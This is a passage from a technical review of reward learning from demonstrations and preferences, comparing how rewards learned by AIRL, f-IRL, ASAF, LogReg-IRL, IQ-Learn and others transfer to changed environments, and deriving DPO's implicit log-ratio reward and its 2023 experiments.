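| True reward | – | −8.45 | 315.5 |

The two AIRL rows are the most informative comparison because they differ only in the restriction on the reward. The restriction closes 98% of the gap between unrestricted AIRL and the true reward in the maze, and 48% on the ant.

In the maze, retraining on unrestricted AIRL's reward gained nothing, since it did only about as well as GAIL's old policy. The agent kept heading for the route that the wall now blocks, as one would expect from a reward that equals the expert's log-probabilities. The GAN-GCL results provide little evidence about transfer, because GAN-GCL had already done poorly at learning rewards for the original tasks.

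There are several possible reasons why the ant reached only 130.3 with the learned reward but 315.5 with the true one. The state-only reward may lack something that matters, such as a penalty for effort. This is plausible because restricting the reward to states also halved AIRL's score on Half-Cheetah in Fu and colleagues' imitation benchmark, where the environment did not change. The reward may also have been wrong in the states that a crawling ant visits, since a running ant rarely gets into them and the discriminator had little data there. Or the reward may have been right but harder for TRPO to optimize than the true one. Training a new policy on the learned reward with the ant intact would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

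Two continuous-control tasks with one change each are also a small sample. The demonstrations came from an agent trained with TRPO on the true reward. Such an agent is more consistent and closer to optimal than people usually are, so the tests don't show whether rewards learned from human demonstrations transfer as well.

### State-only rewards without AIRL's discriminator

If a reward transfers because it depends only on the state, other IRL methods with state-only rewards should do as well as AIRL. Ni and colleagues provide some evidence that they do. Their method, f-IRL, trains a policy on the current reward, compares the states the policy visits with those the expert visits, and adjusts the reward to reduce a divergence between the two distributions. It can use a plain discriminator to estimate the ratio of the two state densities, but that discriminator doesn't use the policy's log-probabilities.

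On the disabled ant, Ni and colleagues report scores of 141.1 for f-IRL and 145.5 for a version of maximum-entropy IRL. They list 130.3 for AIRL and 315.5 for the true reward, the same figures Fu and colleagues reported. For GAIL's old policy they list −29.9, which is Fu and colleagues' score for the maze (the ant's was −58.8). They therefore appear to have copied these three numbers from the earlier paper, one of them from the wrong column. If so, they are comparing policies trained with SAC with policies that another group trained with TRPO, and a lead of 11 or 15 points is no reason to prefer either method to AIRL.

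Three methods with state-only rewards all reached between 41% and 46% of the true reward's score, and two of them did so without subtracting $\log\pi$. This suggests that restricting the reward to states accounts for most of the transfer. Ni and colleagues also used neural networks for their rewards, so this much transfer doesn't require the linear reward that Fu and colleagues used.

Their results on HalfCheetah undermine one explanation for the ant's shortfall. They learned state-only rewards from a single demonstration, then trained new agents on those rewards from scratch in the same environment. The agents reached 96% of the expert's return with rewards from maximum-entropy IRL and 102% with rewards from f-IRL. A state-only reward can be good enough for that task, so AIRL's loss of half its score there may have more to do with how AIRL learns the reward than with the restriction to states.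 The comparison is loose, since the two studies used different optimizers and their experts' scores differ by a factor of almost seven.

AIRL performed poorly when Ni and colleagues reran it with SAC. It reached 19% of the expert's return on HalfCheetah and no more than 1% on the ant and two other robots, whether it had 1, 4 or 16 demonstrations. A new agent trained on its HalfCheetah reward scored −3% of the expert's return. A reward that can't reproduce the behaviour in its own environment is unlikely to transfer to another. However, these runs had already failed at imitation, so they are evidence that AIRL can be hard to train, but they don't show how well its reward transfers when training succeeds.

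### How the RL algorithm affects the reward

Zhang, Liu and colleagues think SAC causes such results. They cite three other studies, by Arnob (2020), Xu, Gao and Hsu (2022), and Hoshino and colleagues (2022), in which AIRL with SAC transferred poorly. In their own experiments, they use either PPO or SAC to train the policy while AIRL learns the reward, and either PPO or SAC to train the new policy afterwards, which gives four combinations.

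They tested these on five transfers, with five random seeds each:

- from a maze with its opening on the right to one with its opening on the left;
- from the same right-hand maze to a more complicated maze;
- from a third maze to that complicated maze;
- from the ant to the disabled ant;
- from the ant to one with legs twice as long.

The comparison also included an off-policy IRL method, a policy cloned from the expert, a random policy, and SAC trained on the true reward.

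Rewards that AIRL learned with SAC transferred poorly, whichever algorithm trained the new policy. When AIRL learned the reward with PPO, a new policy trained with SAC did well on all five transfers and came close to one trained with SAC on the true reward. Using PPO for both stages beat the other baselines on the first transfer but not on all five. Zhang, Liu and colleagues therefore recommend a hybrid that learns the reward with PPO and trains the new policy with SAC.

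The hybrid's result on the disabled ant looks much better than Fu and colleagues' 130.3 out of 315.5. Zhang, Liu and colleagues show their scores only as learning curves, so an exact comparison isn't possible. The same learned reward did better with SAC than with PPO, so part of the original shortfall may well have come from training the policy on the learned reward and not from the reward itself.

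They also checked whether the hybrid's results depended on when training stopped. They tested the rewards from five random points in the last million training steps and from the end of training, and all six transferred well. This stability is encouraging because, if the learner were still far from the expert, the reward would contain a large error term that changes with the learner. The hybrid also worked with either 10,000 or a million expert samples.

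As printed, however, the algorithm trains the new policy on $\log D - \log(1-D)$, the discriminator's whole logit, rather than on $g$. If that logit still contains the old policy's log-probability, it should be zero everywhere the old policy visits once training has converged, and a new policy could learn very little from it. The code presumably does something else, but how to interpret the result depends heavily on which part of the discriminator it transfers.

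Their explanation relies on a theorem about SAC's entropy bonus that assumes the expert isn't rewarded for entropy. The experts in their imitation experiments were SAC agents, which are. If the transfer experiments used the same kind of expert, the theorem doesn't apply to them.

A simpler explanation is that AIRL with SAC counts entropy twice, because AIRL's reward already contains an entropy bonus and SAC adds its own. The learner would then stay more random than the expert and visit different states, and the state-only $g$ would reflect that difference. SAC's reuse of old experience could make this worse if the discriminator's negative examples also come from old policies. Running SAC without its own entropy bonus would test the double-counting explanation.

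Good imitation doesn't guarantee a good reward. On four robot tasks without transfer, Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that AIRL with SAC learned faster than AIRL with PPO and came close to the expert. They argue from such results that a good policy can't come from a bad reward, so improving the policy is enough. Their own transfer experiments make this hard to believe, because AIRL with SAC produced worse rewards than AIRL with PPO despite imitating the expert better.

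Zhang, Liu and colleagues' imitation results also conflict with Ni and colleagues' failed runs, which used SAC on three of the same four robots. Zhang, Liu and colleagues had a million expert samples, while Ni and colleagues had at most 16 demonstrations. Zhang, Liu and colleagues also updated the policy several times per discriminator update to keep the discriminator from overfitting. Either difference might explain the conflicting results.

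The experiments provide much less evidence about the role of the environment. No one measured the rank in the maze or ant environments, so the experiments don't test the rank condition proposed by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, who acknowledge that nobody can check it when the dynamics are unknown. In the most relevant result, rewards learned in two different mazes worked about equally well in the same third maze, so the layout of the training maze didn't matter much, at least for these two layouts.

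### Transferring a policy instead of a reward

*oIRL* (Venuto, Precup and colleagues, 2020) reports larger and more varied transfer tests, but they measure how well policies transfer rather than rewards. The method divides a task among "options", which are sub-policies that run for several steps before another takes over, and gives each option its own discriminator and state-only reward. Venuto and colleagues trained policies with AIRL and with oIRL, then moved them to new environments without retraining. The last column gives the score of PPO trained on the true reward.

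| New environment | AIRL | oIRL, 2 options | oIRL, 4 options | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, legs doubled in length | −11.6 | 4.7 | −1.7 | 142.9 |
| Ant, one leg shortened | 134.3 | 122.6 | 167.1 | 335.4 |
| Grid, gap in lava moved | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Grid maze, barrier moved | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 1.00 |
| Long-legged ant in a maze | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Short-legged ant in a maze | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
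| Long-legged ant pushing a block | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Short-legged ant pushing a block | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.86 |

With four options, oIRL beat AIRL on every task. With two options, it did worse than AIRL on the ant with one shortened leg, although Venuto and colleagues say their algorithm does better on both basic ant tasks. The results support their claim that options make policies more portable. Nobody trained a new policy on the learned rewards, so the results don't support the claim that the rewards are portable too.

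The second row also shows that transfer scores don't always reflect the learned reward. AIRL's old policy scored 134.3 on an ant with one shortened leg, or 40% of the score achieved with the true reward. This is almost the same percentage as in Fu and colleagues' test, where a new policy had learned from AIRL's reward. If the damage is mild enough, an old policy can earn such a score without retraining. Fu and colleagues' ant had lost the use of two legs, and GAIL's old policy failed on it completely, so their result probably does reflect the reward. Still, the best control would have been AIRL's own old policy, which they didn't include.

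The ant with doubled legs shows the difference between transferring a policy and transferring a reward more clearly. AIRL's old policy scored −11.6 on it, compared with 142.9 for the true reward. Zhang, Liu and colleagues made the same change to their ant, and a new policy trained on AIRL's reward came close to one trained on the true reward. The implementations differ, but one would expect these results if the learned reward still works after the change and the old gait doesn't.

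## Discriminators made of two policies

In AIRL's discriminator, $\exp f$ takes the place of the expert's policy, but its values need not sum to 1 over actions. Barde and colleagues replace it with a normalized policy $\tilde\pi$. If $\pi_G$ is the policy that generated the negative examples, the logit for a single action becomes $\log\tilde\pi(a|s) - \log\pi_G(a|s)$. Training the classifier trains this policy, so their method, adversarial soft advantage fitting (ASAF), has no RL step and no separate reward.

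### Training the classifier trains the policy

ASAF was designed for whole trajectories, with the discriminator

$$D(\tau) = \frac{\prod_t\tilde\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\prod_t\tilde\pi(a_t|s_t) + \prod_t\pi_G(a_t|s_t)}.$$

The initial-state and transition probabilities cancel, as they do in Finn and colleagues' discriminator. But a policy's trajectory distribution is already normalized, so there is no normalizing constant to train.

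Lemma 1 of the paper covers distributions in general. Let $\tilde p$ be the learned distribution in the discriminator $\tilde p/(\tilde p + p_G)$. For a fixed generator $p_G$, this ratio increases strictly with $\tilde p$, so the discriminator is optimal only when $\tilde p$ equals the expert's distribution $p_E$. Since $p_E$ is also the best possible generator, solving the discriminator's problem also solves the generator's. Theorem 1 applies this to policies and shows that the best $\tilde\pi$ gives each trajectory the same product of action probabilities as the expert does, whatever $\pi_G$ is.

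The algorithm repeats two steps:

1. Run $\pi_G$ to collect trajectories, and train $\tilde\pi$ by logistic regression to distinguish the expert's trajectories from these.
2. Copy $\tilde\pi$ into $\pi_G$.

This works only if $\tilde\pi$ is easy to sample from and to evaluate. Barde and colleagues use a softmax for discrete actions and a Gaussian for continuous ones.

Immediately after a copy, the two policies are equal and $D$ is 1/2 everywhere. The expected gradient of the classification loss is then

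$$-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\Big[\sum_t\nabla\log\tilde\pi(a_t|s_t)\Big] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_G}\Big[\sum_t\nabla\log\tilde\pi(a_t|s_t)\Big].$$

The second term is zero, because it averages the gradient of a policy's log-probability over that policy's own actions. The remaining term is half the gradient of behavioural cloning. The loop can only settle where this gradient is zero, so ASAF and behavioural cloning have the same stationary points for a given set of demonstrations. They may still update the policy differently along the way, because the gradient changes as soon as $\tilde\pi$ moves away from $\pi_G$, and on the small tasks Barde and colleagues trained for 50 epochs between copies.

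This weakens two arguments for the adversarial setup. Finn and colleagues argued that a simple policy can learn to pass an obstacle on one side if the discriminator's energy is flexible enough to represent both routes, but ASAF's discriminator is only as flexible as its policy. Barde and colleagues say that single-step ASAF avoids compounding errors because it learns from the learner's trajectories as well as the expert's, but at a resting point the learner's trajectories contribute nothing to the expected gradient.

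### Windows and single steps

A trajectory's logit is the sum of the log-ratios of all its steps, so the algorithm needs complete episodes. Barde and colleagues therefore also tried ASAF-w, which treats windows of $w$ steps as if they were trajectories, and ASAF-1, which classifies single steps. In both variants the cancellation is no longer exact, because the probability of a window's first state depends on the policy that led there. ASAF-1 in effect assumes that expert and learner visit states equally often.

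In AIRL, $f$ can account for any difference in how often the expert and learner visit a state by adding $\log(\rho_E(s)/\rho_\pi(s))$ to its value for every action. A normalized policy can't raise all its log-probabilities together, so the difference distorts its action probabilities. Suppose that in some state the expert picks the first of two actions with probability 0.8 and the current learner picks it with probability 0.5. If the expert visits the state ten times as often as the learner, the best classifier gives the first action $\tilde\pi = 0.73$. If the learner visits it ten times as often as the expert, the best classifier gives it 0.97. Once the learner matches the expert in a state, the expected gradient there is zero however often each visits it, so the false assumption affects how ASAF-1 learns more than the policy it ends up with.

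The paper's appendix describes a version without this error, adversarial soft Q-fitting (ASQF). It keeps AIRL's unnormalized $f$ and then computes the policy as $\exp f(s,a)/\sum_{a'}\exp f(s,a')$. The occupancy term is the same for all actions in a state, so it cancels. ASQF did well on small tasks but got worse as the observations grew from 2 dimensions to 960, and ASAF-1 often beat it. Barde and colleagues suspect that $f$ has to be trained on several actions in each state to learn the normalizer, which is built into a normalized policy.

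### Comparisons with GAIL, AIRL and SQIL

Barde and colleagues compared ASAF with GAIL, AIRL and soft Q imitation learning (SQIL). SQIL runs RL with a fixed reward of 1 for the expert's steps and 0 for the learner's own. As the learner improves, more of its steps resemble the expert's but still earn 0, which can destabilize training.

On six classic control tasks, such as balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, each method had 10 demonstrations and the same amount of hyperparameter tuning. All three versions of ASAF quickly reached the expert's performance and stayed there. The other methods sometimes got worse after doing well. This decline is a practical problem in imitation learning because, without the true reward, nobody can tell when to stop training.

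The full-trajectory version did badly on simulated robots, where each method had 25 demonstrations. It collected 25 episodes before each update, or 25,000 steps on HalfCheetah, while the other two versions updated every 2,000 steps. ASAF-1 did well on all four robots. GAIL was inconsistent despite extensive tuning, and SQIL was even less stable than on the small tasks. Barde and colleagues left AIRL out of these tests, citing Fu and colleagues' finding that it performs about as well as GAIL.

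The last task was Pommerman, a game in which the learner must cross a map and eliminate an opponent with bombs. The opponent moved at random and couldn't lay bombs, and the demonstrations came from a program that had won a Pommerman competition. With 150 demonstrations, behavioural cloning and all three versions of ASAF beat GAIL, AIRL and SQIL. Barde and colleagues also varied the number of demonstrations from 1 to 300. Behavioural cloning is the more informative baseline because it shares its resting points with ASAF, and its success suggests that ASAF's advantage over GAIL and AIRL may come largely from avoiding RL.

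In another experiment, Barde and colleagues trained ASAF-1 on the ant task with demonstrations from agents that scored about 1,000, 2,000 and so on up to 5,000. It learned to perform at roughly the level of its demonstrator, as an imitator should. But this also means that it copied each agent's level of skill without separating that from the agent's goal.

### A log-ratio that equals a shaped reward

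Uchibe and Doya published a related classifier in 2014, three years before AIRL. It compares the expert with a baseline, and its logit contains a reward. *Model-Free Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Logistic Regression* (Uchibe, 2017) extended the method to neural networks under the name LogReg-IRL. A conference version, *Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Logistic Regression*, appeared in 2016.

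In this model the expert chooses the probabilities of the next state directly. It receives a reward $r(s)$ but pays a KL penalty for departing from baseline probabilities $b(s'|s)$, such as those that random actions would produce. With a penalty weight of 1, the best choice $p_E(s'|s)$ is proportional to $b(s'|s)\exp(\gamma V(s'))$, where $V$ is the optimal value, and the normalizer is $\exp(V(s)-r(s))$. Taking logarithms gives

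$$\log\frac{p_E(s'|s)}{b(s'|s)} = r(s) + \gamma V(s') - V(s).$$

The right side has the same form as AIRL's $g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$. The left side is a log-ratio of two behaviours. It is the log-ratio of two policies if the dynamics are deterministic and every action leads to a different state.

LogReg-IRL estimates both sides with two classifiers. The first distinguishes the expert's states from the baseline's and so learns how much more often the expert visits each state. The second distinguishes pairs of successive states, and its logit is the first classifier's output plus $r(s) + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$. The first classifier is meant to keep differences in occupancy out of the reward, which AIRL's discriminator doesn't do. The baseline data are fixed, so reward learning involves no adversarial loop and no RL. On the board game Reversi, LogReg-IRL took 4.5 hours, compared with 38.5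 hours for a maximum-entropy IRL method that solves the RL problem repeatedly.

Uchibe and Doya (2020), in *Forward and inverse reinforcement learning sharing network weights and hyperparameters*, turned this into an adversarial method called entropy-regularized imitation learning (ERIL). The learner's current policy $\pi_L$ now serves as the baseline, and the expert's objective includes both an entropy bonus with weight $\alpha$ and a KL penalty with weight $\lambda$ for departing from $\pi_L$. Its optimal policy satisfies

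$$(\alpha+\lambda)\log\pi_E(a|s) = r(s) + \lambda\log\pi_L(a|s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')] - V(s).$$

Subtracting $(\alpha+\lambda)\log\pi_L(a|s)$ from both sides gives the log-ratio that the classifier needs:

$$(\alpha+\lambda)\log\frac{\pi_E(a|s)}{\pi_L(a|s)} = r(s) - \alpha\log\pi_L(a|s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')] - V(s).$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\lambda = 0$, the right side is AIRL's logit, a shaped reward minus the learner's log-probability. With $\alpha = 0$ and $\lambda = 1$, the log-probability disappears, and the log-ratio equals the shaped reward, as in LogReg-IRL. Both classifiers compare the expert with another policy. If the expert's objective adds only an entropy bonus to the reward, it doesn't include that other policy, so the logit must subtract the policy's log-probability. If the objective instead penalizes the expert for departing from that policy, the log-ratio is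 already the penalty that the reward had to offset. In a one-step problem there is no next state, and the log-ratio is the reward minus a quantity that depends only on the state, which is the form that DPO uses.

The reward inferred from a log-ratio depends on the baseline, which Uchibe calls a major limitation. An expert who behaves exactly like the baseline appears to have no preferences, since a constant reward explains its behaviour. ERIL, more strangely, assumes that the expert's objective depends on a learner that didn't exist when the expert was recorded. This probably matters little, because Uchibe and Doya set $\alpha = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$ in their simulated robot tasks, and the penalty vanishes once the learner matches the expert. On those six tasks ERIL outperformed GAIL, behavioural cloning and three off-policy methods, but the comparison didn't include AIRL. In a reaching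 task with a robot arm, the state classifier was vital when the learner started from different positions than the expert, as expected if it corrects for occupancy.

Uchibe's experiments on six Atari games show more directly how useful the recovered functions are. The expert data were 1.5 million frames of human play. For the baseline, Uchibe took one random action from every state the players had visited, so the two sets had the same states and the first classifier was unnecessary. Agents learned fastest when they used the game's own score as the reward and started from the recovered value function. Agents trained on the recovered reward ended up worse than those trained on the score, though with the recovered value function they slightly surpassed the human players on two games. But on Reversi, the recovered reward and value function together worked best, perhaps because the true reward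 arrives only at the end of the game. Neither experiment tests transfer as Fu and colleagues' maze does.

### IQ-Learn: a policy and a reward in one function

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, also avoid a separate reward network, but they learn a soft Q-function and not only a policy. With $V(s) = \log\sum_a\exp Q(s,a)$, it determines both

$$\pi_Q(a|s) = \exp\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')].$$

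In the earlier example with 16 states and 4 actions, a policy fixed only 48 of the reward's 64 numbers. A Q-function has all 64, so it always specifies one reward. For any $Q$, the best policy under $r_Q$ is $\pi_Q$, so instead of optimizing the reward and policy against each other, IRL can maximize a single concave function of $Q$ without a discriminator.

Garg and colleagues allow several ways of penalizing the reward. Their main choice for simulated robots and Atari games penalizes its square, with some weight $k$. By an identity in their paper, the average of $V(s) - \gamma V(s')$ over any policy's discounted experience depends only on the initial states. Applied to the expert's experience, it reduces the objective to

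$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[\log\pi_Q(a|s)] - k\,\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[r_Q(s,a)^2].$$

This is behavioural cloning plus a penalty on large rewards. The penalty depends on the environment's dynamics because $r_Q$ includes the value of the next state. Garg and colleagues use this form when the learner can't interact with the environment. Otherwise they estimate the $V$ terms partly from the learner's own experience. That estimate has the same expected value but trains $Q$ in more states.

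IQ-Learn performed well as an imitation method. From a single demonstration, it scored 5,227 on a simulated humanoid, compared with 5,313 for the expert and 233 for GAIL. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, its rewards had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones. But a high correlation in the training environment is no evidence that the rewards transfer to other environments, and Garg and colleagues acknowledge that they depend on the dynamics and can't simply be reused there.

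The example with two end states, worth 1 and 0, shows why. Suppose IQ-Learn recovers the true soft Q-values of 1 for left and 0 for right. It computes the reward of a transition as $Q(s,a) - V(s')$, which is zero for both actions during training. After the actions swap destinations, the reward becomes $1 - 0 = 1$ for going left and $0 - 1 = -1$ for going right. Adding the end states' rewards gives a total of 1 for left and 0 for right, so the agent still goes left 73% of the time, as it did with the old soft advantages.

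Garg and colleagues suggest training an explicit reward model on the finished Q-function. If the model stored the zeros from the training environment, the agent would correctly switch to going right. However, demonstrations alone don't determine the true Q-values, and the penalty favours the smallest squared rewards. Even when the penalty is weak enough for the policy to match the expert, it assigns half of the difference of 1 to the choice of action and half to the end state. After the swap, the halves cancel and the agent chooses at random. Only a restriction such as AIRL's state-only reward would assign the whole difference to the end state. Garg and colleagues describe a state-only variant, which also needs no record of the expert's actions.

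ASAF's logit is zero at convergence, which leaves only the learned policy's log-probabilities. These are the expert's soft advantages, the same entangled reward that unrestricted AIRL learns. Barde and colleagues leave robust rewards to future work. One option would be to fit $g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$ to $\log\tilde\pi(a|s)$ on recorded transitions after training, since the two are equal for AIRL's $g$ and $h$ at the optimum. This would require the same assumptions as AIRL's theorem, including deterministic dynamics and linked states, but the reward could be fitted by least squares, without an adversary.

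## DPO's reward written as a log-ratio, and the sources its authors cite

DPO also trains a policy by training a classifier, but its data are people's choices between two answers instead of an expert's demonstrations. Rafailov and colleagues solve the KL-penalized RLHF objective for the best policy, rearrange the solution to get the reward, and substitute that reward into the Bradley–Terry model of choices.

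### From the optimal policy to the loss

Take a prompt $x$ and a known reward $r$. Multiply the reference probability of each answer by its exponentiated reward and normalize:

$$\pi_r(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Writing the reward in terms of $\pi_r$ turns the objective for any policy $\pi$ into

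$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) &= \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{\pi(y|x)}\right]\\
&= \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r).
\end{aligned}$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is smallest when $\pi = \pi_r$, so $\pi_r$ is the optimal policy. By the same argument, a soft-optimal agent's policy is the exponential of its soft advantage. Here the reference policy also weights the answers.

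Nobody can compute $\pi_r$ directly, because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ answers of 100 tokens. Standard RLHF approximates $\pi_r$ with an RL algorithm. Rafailov and colleagues instead take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

So any reward equals $\beta$ times the log-ratio between its own optimal policy and the reference policy, plus a number that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and in that difference $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels:

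$$P(y_1\succ y_2\,|\,x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y_1|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y_2|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2|x)}\right).$$

To learn from real choices, put a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi_r$ and make the observed choices as likely as possible. Each answer then has an implicit reward,

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log\pi_\theta(y|x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big],$$

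and the loss, with $y_w$ again the preferred answer and $y_l$ the other, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

This is the ordinary loss for training a reward model, except that the implicit reward replaces the output of a reward network. Each comparison requires four log-probabilities, one for each answer under each model. Training doesn't require generating text, and there is no RL stage afterwards because $\pi_\theta$ is already the optimal policy for the reward it defines.

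A small example with $\beta = 1$ and three possible answers shows what happens to $Z$:

| Answer | $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | Reward $r$ | $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r)$ | $\pi_r$ | $\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.375 | −0.47 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.69 | 0.6 | 0.375 | 0.22 |
| C | 0.1 | 1.39 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.92 |

The fourth column sums to $Z = 1.6$, so every log-ratio is $\log 1.6 = 0.47$ below the true reward, and the differences between answers are unchanged. C has the highest reward but is not the most probable answer, because the reference policy rarely produces it.

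The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is meant to be the model that generated the answers in the dataset, but developers who use a public dataset often don't have that model. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues fine-tune a model on the preferred answers and use it as the reference, so that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is at least close to the distribution of the data.

### The gradient and its weight

The gradient of the loss is

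$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l|x)\big)\Big].$$

A gradient-descent step raises the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the other answer. The factor in front weights each pair by the probability that the current implicit reward assigns to the wrong choice. At the start of training, $\pi_\theta = \pi_{\text{ref}}$, so all implicit rewards are zero and every pair has weight 1/2. If the preferred answer's implicit reward becomes 2 higher than the other's, the weight falls to 0.12, and if it becomes 2 lower, the weight rises to 0.88. Training therefore gives more weight to the pairs that the model still ranks wrongly, as in any logistic regression.

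The coefficient $\beta$ determines how far the policy must move before the weight becomes small. For $\beta = 1$, a lead of 2 means that the odds of the preferred answer over the other one have grown by a factor of $e^2 \approx 7$ relative to the reference policy. For $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is $e^{20}$, or almost 500 million. Because an answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, two answers of 100 tokens each can produce this factor with an average log-probability change of only 0.1 per token.

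Without the weight, training would maximize $\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x) - \log\pi_\theta(y_l|x)$, which has no upper limit because the second log-probability can decrease without bound. Rafailov and colleagues report that this can cause the language model to degenerate.

The weight slows this process but doesn't always stop it. If 73% of people prefer one answer to another, the best difference in implicit reward is about 1, and training settles there. But if a dataset has only one label for each pair, a wider gap always reduces the loss, whatever the value of $\beta$. A separate reward model has the same problem, but in standard RLHF, the RL stage then balances the finite reward it has learned against the KL penalty. DPO has no later stage, so on data like these, the size of the gap depends on the network's limited flexibility and on when training stops.

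### Which reward the log-ratio selects

Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, $r(x,y) - r'(x,y) = f(x)$. Equivalent rewards predict the same choices and have the same optimal policy under the KL-regularized objective, so any of them can be used if only the policy is needed. When the whole answer is a single action, there is no next state whose potential could enter the reward, so reward shaping can only add a function of the prompt.

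By Theorem 1 of the DPO paper, under mild assumptions, every equivalence class contains a reward of the form $\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$ for some policy $\pi$. The theorem covers the Bradley–Terry model and the Plackett–Luce model, which extends it to rankings of several answers. The proof subtracts $\beta\log Z(x)$ from any reward $r$ in the class. The result is still in the class, since only a function of the prompt has changed, and by the formula above it equals $\beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The reference policy must give every answer a positive probability, as a language model's softmax does. Writing the reward as a log-ratio thus doesn't rule out any pattern of preferences that an unrestricted reward model could express. However, the theorem assumes that $\pi$ can be any distribution, and it doesn't establish what a particular network will learn from a finite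 set of comparisons.

The log-ratio picks out the member of the class that satisfies

$$\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big) = 1$$

for every prompt. The left side is the partition function of the optimal policy. For the implicit reward each term equals $\pi(y|x)$, so the condition only says that the probabilities sum to 1. Adding $f(x)$ to the reward would multiply the sum by $\exp(f(x)/\beta)$, so no other member of the class qualifies. In the table, the last column is this member: exponentiating its entries and averaging them under the reference policy gives exactly 1.

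The choice makes a policy easier to compute, but it is arbitrary as a measure of quality. An implicit reward of zero means the trained model gives an answer the same probability as the reference model. The implicit rewards for two prompts can be identical even if every answer to one is excellent and every answer to the other is terrible. Only comparisons between answers to the same prompt carry information about people's preferences.

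### The 2023 experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the most controlled task, models continued movie reviews with positive sentiment. A sentiment classifier provided the true reward, so they could plot the reward each method achieved against its KL divergence from the reference policy. Across 22 training runs with different settings, DPO obtained the highest reward at every level of divergence, beating even a version of PPO that had access to the true reward. Since the two methods have the same objective, this suggests that PPO did not fully optimize it.

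The models summarized Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, and GPT-4 compared their summaries with human-written ones. At sampling temperature 0, where a model always chooses its most probable next token, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's about 57%. PPO's results worsened more than DPO's at higher temperatures.

A difference of four points is small for an automated judge, so the human evaluation matters more. People preferred DPO's summaries at temperature 0.25 to PPO's at temperature 0 in 58% of 272 responses, with a standard error of about three points. In the same comparison, GPT-4 preferred DPO 54% of the time when the prompt also asked which summary was more concise, but only 47% with a simpler prompt.

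The researchers then tested the two summarization models on news articles from the CNN/DailyMail dataset, without further training. DPO's win rate against the reference summaries was 0.36 at temperature 0 and 0.31 at temperature 0.25, compared with 0.26 and 0.23 for PPO. This is initial evidence that DPO's policy performs at least as well as PPO's on unfamiliar prompts. But the researchers didn't train a new policy on DPO's implicit reward, so the results don't show whether that reward transfers.

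For dialogue, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on a public Anthropic dataset of 170,000 conversations. DPO did about as well as sampling 128 answers and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest, a method far too slow for everyday use. The comparison with PPO was weak because they tried one publicly available PPO model and couldn't get it to outperform the untuned base model, so they used the best-of-128 method as a rough substitute for PPO.

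DPO has since become a standard method with many variants. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls it the most prominent algorithm of its kind. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, praise its simplicity and efficiency but describe the research on it as fragmented.

### The sources for the closed-form policy

The formula for $\pi_r$ predates 2023, and Rafailov and colleagues introduce it with the words "following prior work", citing four papers. Two are about weighted regression, which improves a policy by imitating its better actions more strongly: Peters and Schaal (2007) on reward-weighted regression for robot control, and Peng and colleagues (2019) on advantage-weighted regression. The other two, by Korbak and colleagues (2022) and Go and colleagues (2023), are about fine-tuning language models towards a target distribution.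 Rafailov and colleagues also cite these two for the difficulty of estimating $Z(x)$. They present using the mapping between rewards and policies to turn a loss on rewards into a loss on policies as their own key insight.

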